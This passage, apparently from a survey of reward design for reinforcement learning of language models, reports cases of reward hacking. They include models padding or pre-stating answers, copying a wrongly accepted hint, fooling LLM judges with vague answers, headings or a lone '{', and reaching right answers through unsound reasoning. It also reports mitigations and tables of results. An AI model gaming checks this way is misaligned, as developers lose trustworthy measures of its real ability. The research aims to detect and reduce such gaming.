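Even when the slot must come last, the policy can still state its answer in the first line of the reasoning and repeat it in the slot. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, tried to discourage this in multiple-choice medical questions. In one example, the model's entire reasoning section is a statement that the best treatment is ketotifen eye drops, and it then puts the matching letter, B, in the slot. In another, the model reasons at length outside the section meant for reasoning.

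They added a penalty for each behaviour. One applies if the reasoning section resembles stock phrases such as "the correct answer is", as measured by a model that compares meanings. The other applies if too many words precede the reasoning section. The table shows results on 200 of the training dataset's test questions and 200 health questions from another benchmark. A violation is a completion that either detector flags.

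| Model | Violations, medical exam | Accuracy, medical exam | Violations, other health questions | Accuracy, other health questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, comparison model | 11% | 41% | 32% | 20% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, with penalties | 6% | 42% | 36% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, comparison model | 23% | 34% | 45% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, with penalties | 5% | 40% | 20% | 19% |

The Qwen model did better with the penalties on both tests, but the Llama model did worse on the unfamiliar questions. The samples are small, and Tarek and Beheshti measured violations with the same kinds of checks they used for the penalties, so they would have undercounted violations by a policy that had learned to reword its early answers. The first penalty may also punish legitimate reasoning that ends with "the correct answer is B".

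In a later run of the arithmetic experiment, the checker also accepted a wrong number that the prompt supplied as a hint. The policy learned to copy the number, and true accuracy fell from 0.64 to zero in about five steps. The experimenter then added a cruder check, which required at least four equals signs in the completion. With this check, copying almost disappeared and accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.91, probably because the model hardly ever wrote false working that ended in the hint, so training had nothing to reinforce. A stronger model might produce such working more often, and the result comes from one small model with a single seed.

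### Free-form answers

An answer slot works best when the answer is short and has few equivalent forms, but many useful questions have long answers that can be phrased in many ways. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report describes using rules where possible and a trained reward model where the reference answer was free-form. The reward model's training data included the reasoning behind each judgment to make the model more reliable.

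*Mags-RL* combines the two approaches inside the slot. An exact match receives a reward of 1, and any other answer receives 0.5 if a GPT model scores it at least 0.7. The lower reward limits the damage from the judge's mistakes but does not remove the incentive to fool it. If a policy could always get a vague answer approved, that answer would receive 0.5. This would exceed the expected reward for an honest answer whenever the honest answer's chance of an exact match, plus half its chance of being approved without one, was below 0.5.

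The rule doesn't work for long answers such as proofs and explanations. Mistral left proofs out of its training problems, which keeps the reward reliable but gives the policy no direct practice at writing them.

### Right answers from unsound reasoning

A reward that scores only the marked final answer gives a correct answer the same score whether or not the reasoning supports it. A developer who wants valid reasoning therefore has to score more than the final answer.

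Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, examined correct answers from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained only on final answers. They found 131 flaws of six kinds. The most common kind, with 34 instances, was applying an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x when x might be zero. Another 22 were numerical coincidences, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. In 21 cases the solution jumped to the correct result without a valid derivation, which the researchers call a Miracle Step.

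To find the source of these jumps, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 leading candidates. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps and 63% of those with other flaws. If a competition answer lies between 0 and 999, 64 random guesses would include it 6.4% of the time. The model therefore had some access to the answer before it began to reason. They consider memorisation a likely contributor, though the test cannot distinguish it from good estimation.

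They then trained a model with a rubric reward, in which a language model grades the whole solution against criteria written for that problem. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, this model produced at least one correct and sound solution in 1,024 attempts for 62.6% of problems, compared with 26.7% for a model trained on final answers alone. Miracle Steps fell by 71%. The gap between the share of problems with at least one correct answer and the share with at least one sound solution narrowed from 31.2 to 21.3 points, which means that many unsound solutions remained.

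Larger models had the same problem in 2025. On 32 questions chosen because the small model's correct answers had all relied on unsound reasoning, 4 of 29 answers from GPT-5 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini relied on flawed reasoning. These questions were unusually likely to expose the problem, so the rates do not apply to mathematics in general.

The reasoning can contradict the marked answer. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, describe a completion that derived −11 but then put the correct answer, 10, in the box. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images, with four rewards. The table gives averages over five benchmarks. "Consistent accuracy" excludes correct answers that a language model judged inconsistent with the reasoning.

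| Reward | Accuracy | Consistent accuracy | Correct but inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 49.0% | 47.3% | 1.7% |
| Final answer only | 53.6% | 47.4% | 6.2% |
| Plus a score for each reasoning step | 49.1% | 46.8% | 2.3% |
| Plus a judge's score for each completion | 53.8% | 52.3% | 1.5% |
| Plus a ranking of the correct completions | 55.9% | 54.7% | 1.2% |

Training on the final answer raised accuracy by 4.6 points, but nearly all of that gain came from answers that the reasoning did not support. The ranking reward did best on both measures. It uses a language model to rank the reasoning of the correct completions in each group, then adjusts their rewards by up to 0.5 in either direction, with the adjustments averaging zero.

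For example, if one of three correct completions is best and the other two tie, the rewards become 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75. A correct completion always gets at least 0.5 and a wrong one always gets zero, so even a judge that ranks bad reasoning above good cannot make a wrong answer score higher than a right one. A rubric that replaced the answer check would lack this protection.

Rewarding the reasoning matters most when the final answer is easy to get right. In the access-rule task that Arunkumar and colleagues used, rewards based only on the decision levelled off within a few steps, leaving the policy almost nothing to learn from.

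### Choosing a comparison for the slot

The slot determines which text the verifier scores, but developers still have to choose how to compare that text with the reference answer. They can use F1, a hybrid verifier or a language-model judge. In the table, the second column applies when the reference answer is 17, and the third when it is "Bill Clinton" and the policy writes "William Jefferson Clinton".

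| Comparison inside the slot | "16 or 17" | A correct name in another form | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| One parsed value, checked by rules | 0 | 0, unless the rules list the alternative | Numbers, letters and short formulas |
| Token F1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Names and short phrases |
| Rules, then a language model for rejected answers | Depends on the model | Usually 1 | Answers with many equivalent forms |
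| Language model alone | Depends on the model | Usually 1 | Answers that rules cannot compare |

Rules are the best starting point for ordinary mathematics. A hybrid is worth the extra compute when rules reject many correct answers, as they did on the science questions in the audits.

The runs by Jayadas and colleagues suggest that F1 is more useful for search agents, particularly early in training, when exact matches are rare. It is a poor choice for numbers, where sharing a word with the reference answer means little, and for questions where the policy is about equally likely to give either of two answers.

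A language model should be the sole judge only when the other methods cannot judge the answer. Even then, a short slot can help by limiting what the judge sees. For example, it would hide the headings and invented background that persuaded GPT-4o in Su's run. But a lone "{", which fooled Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier, fits in any slot, so the program should reject empty or meaningless content before it calls the judge.
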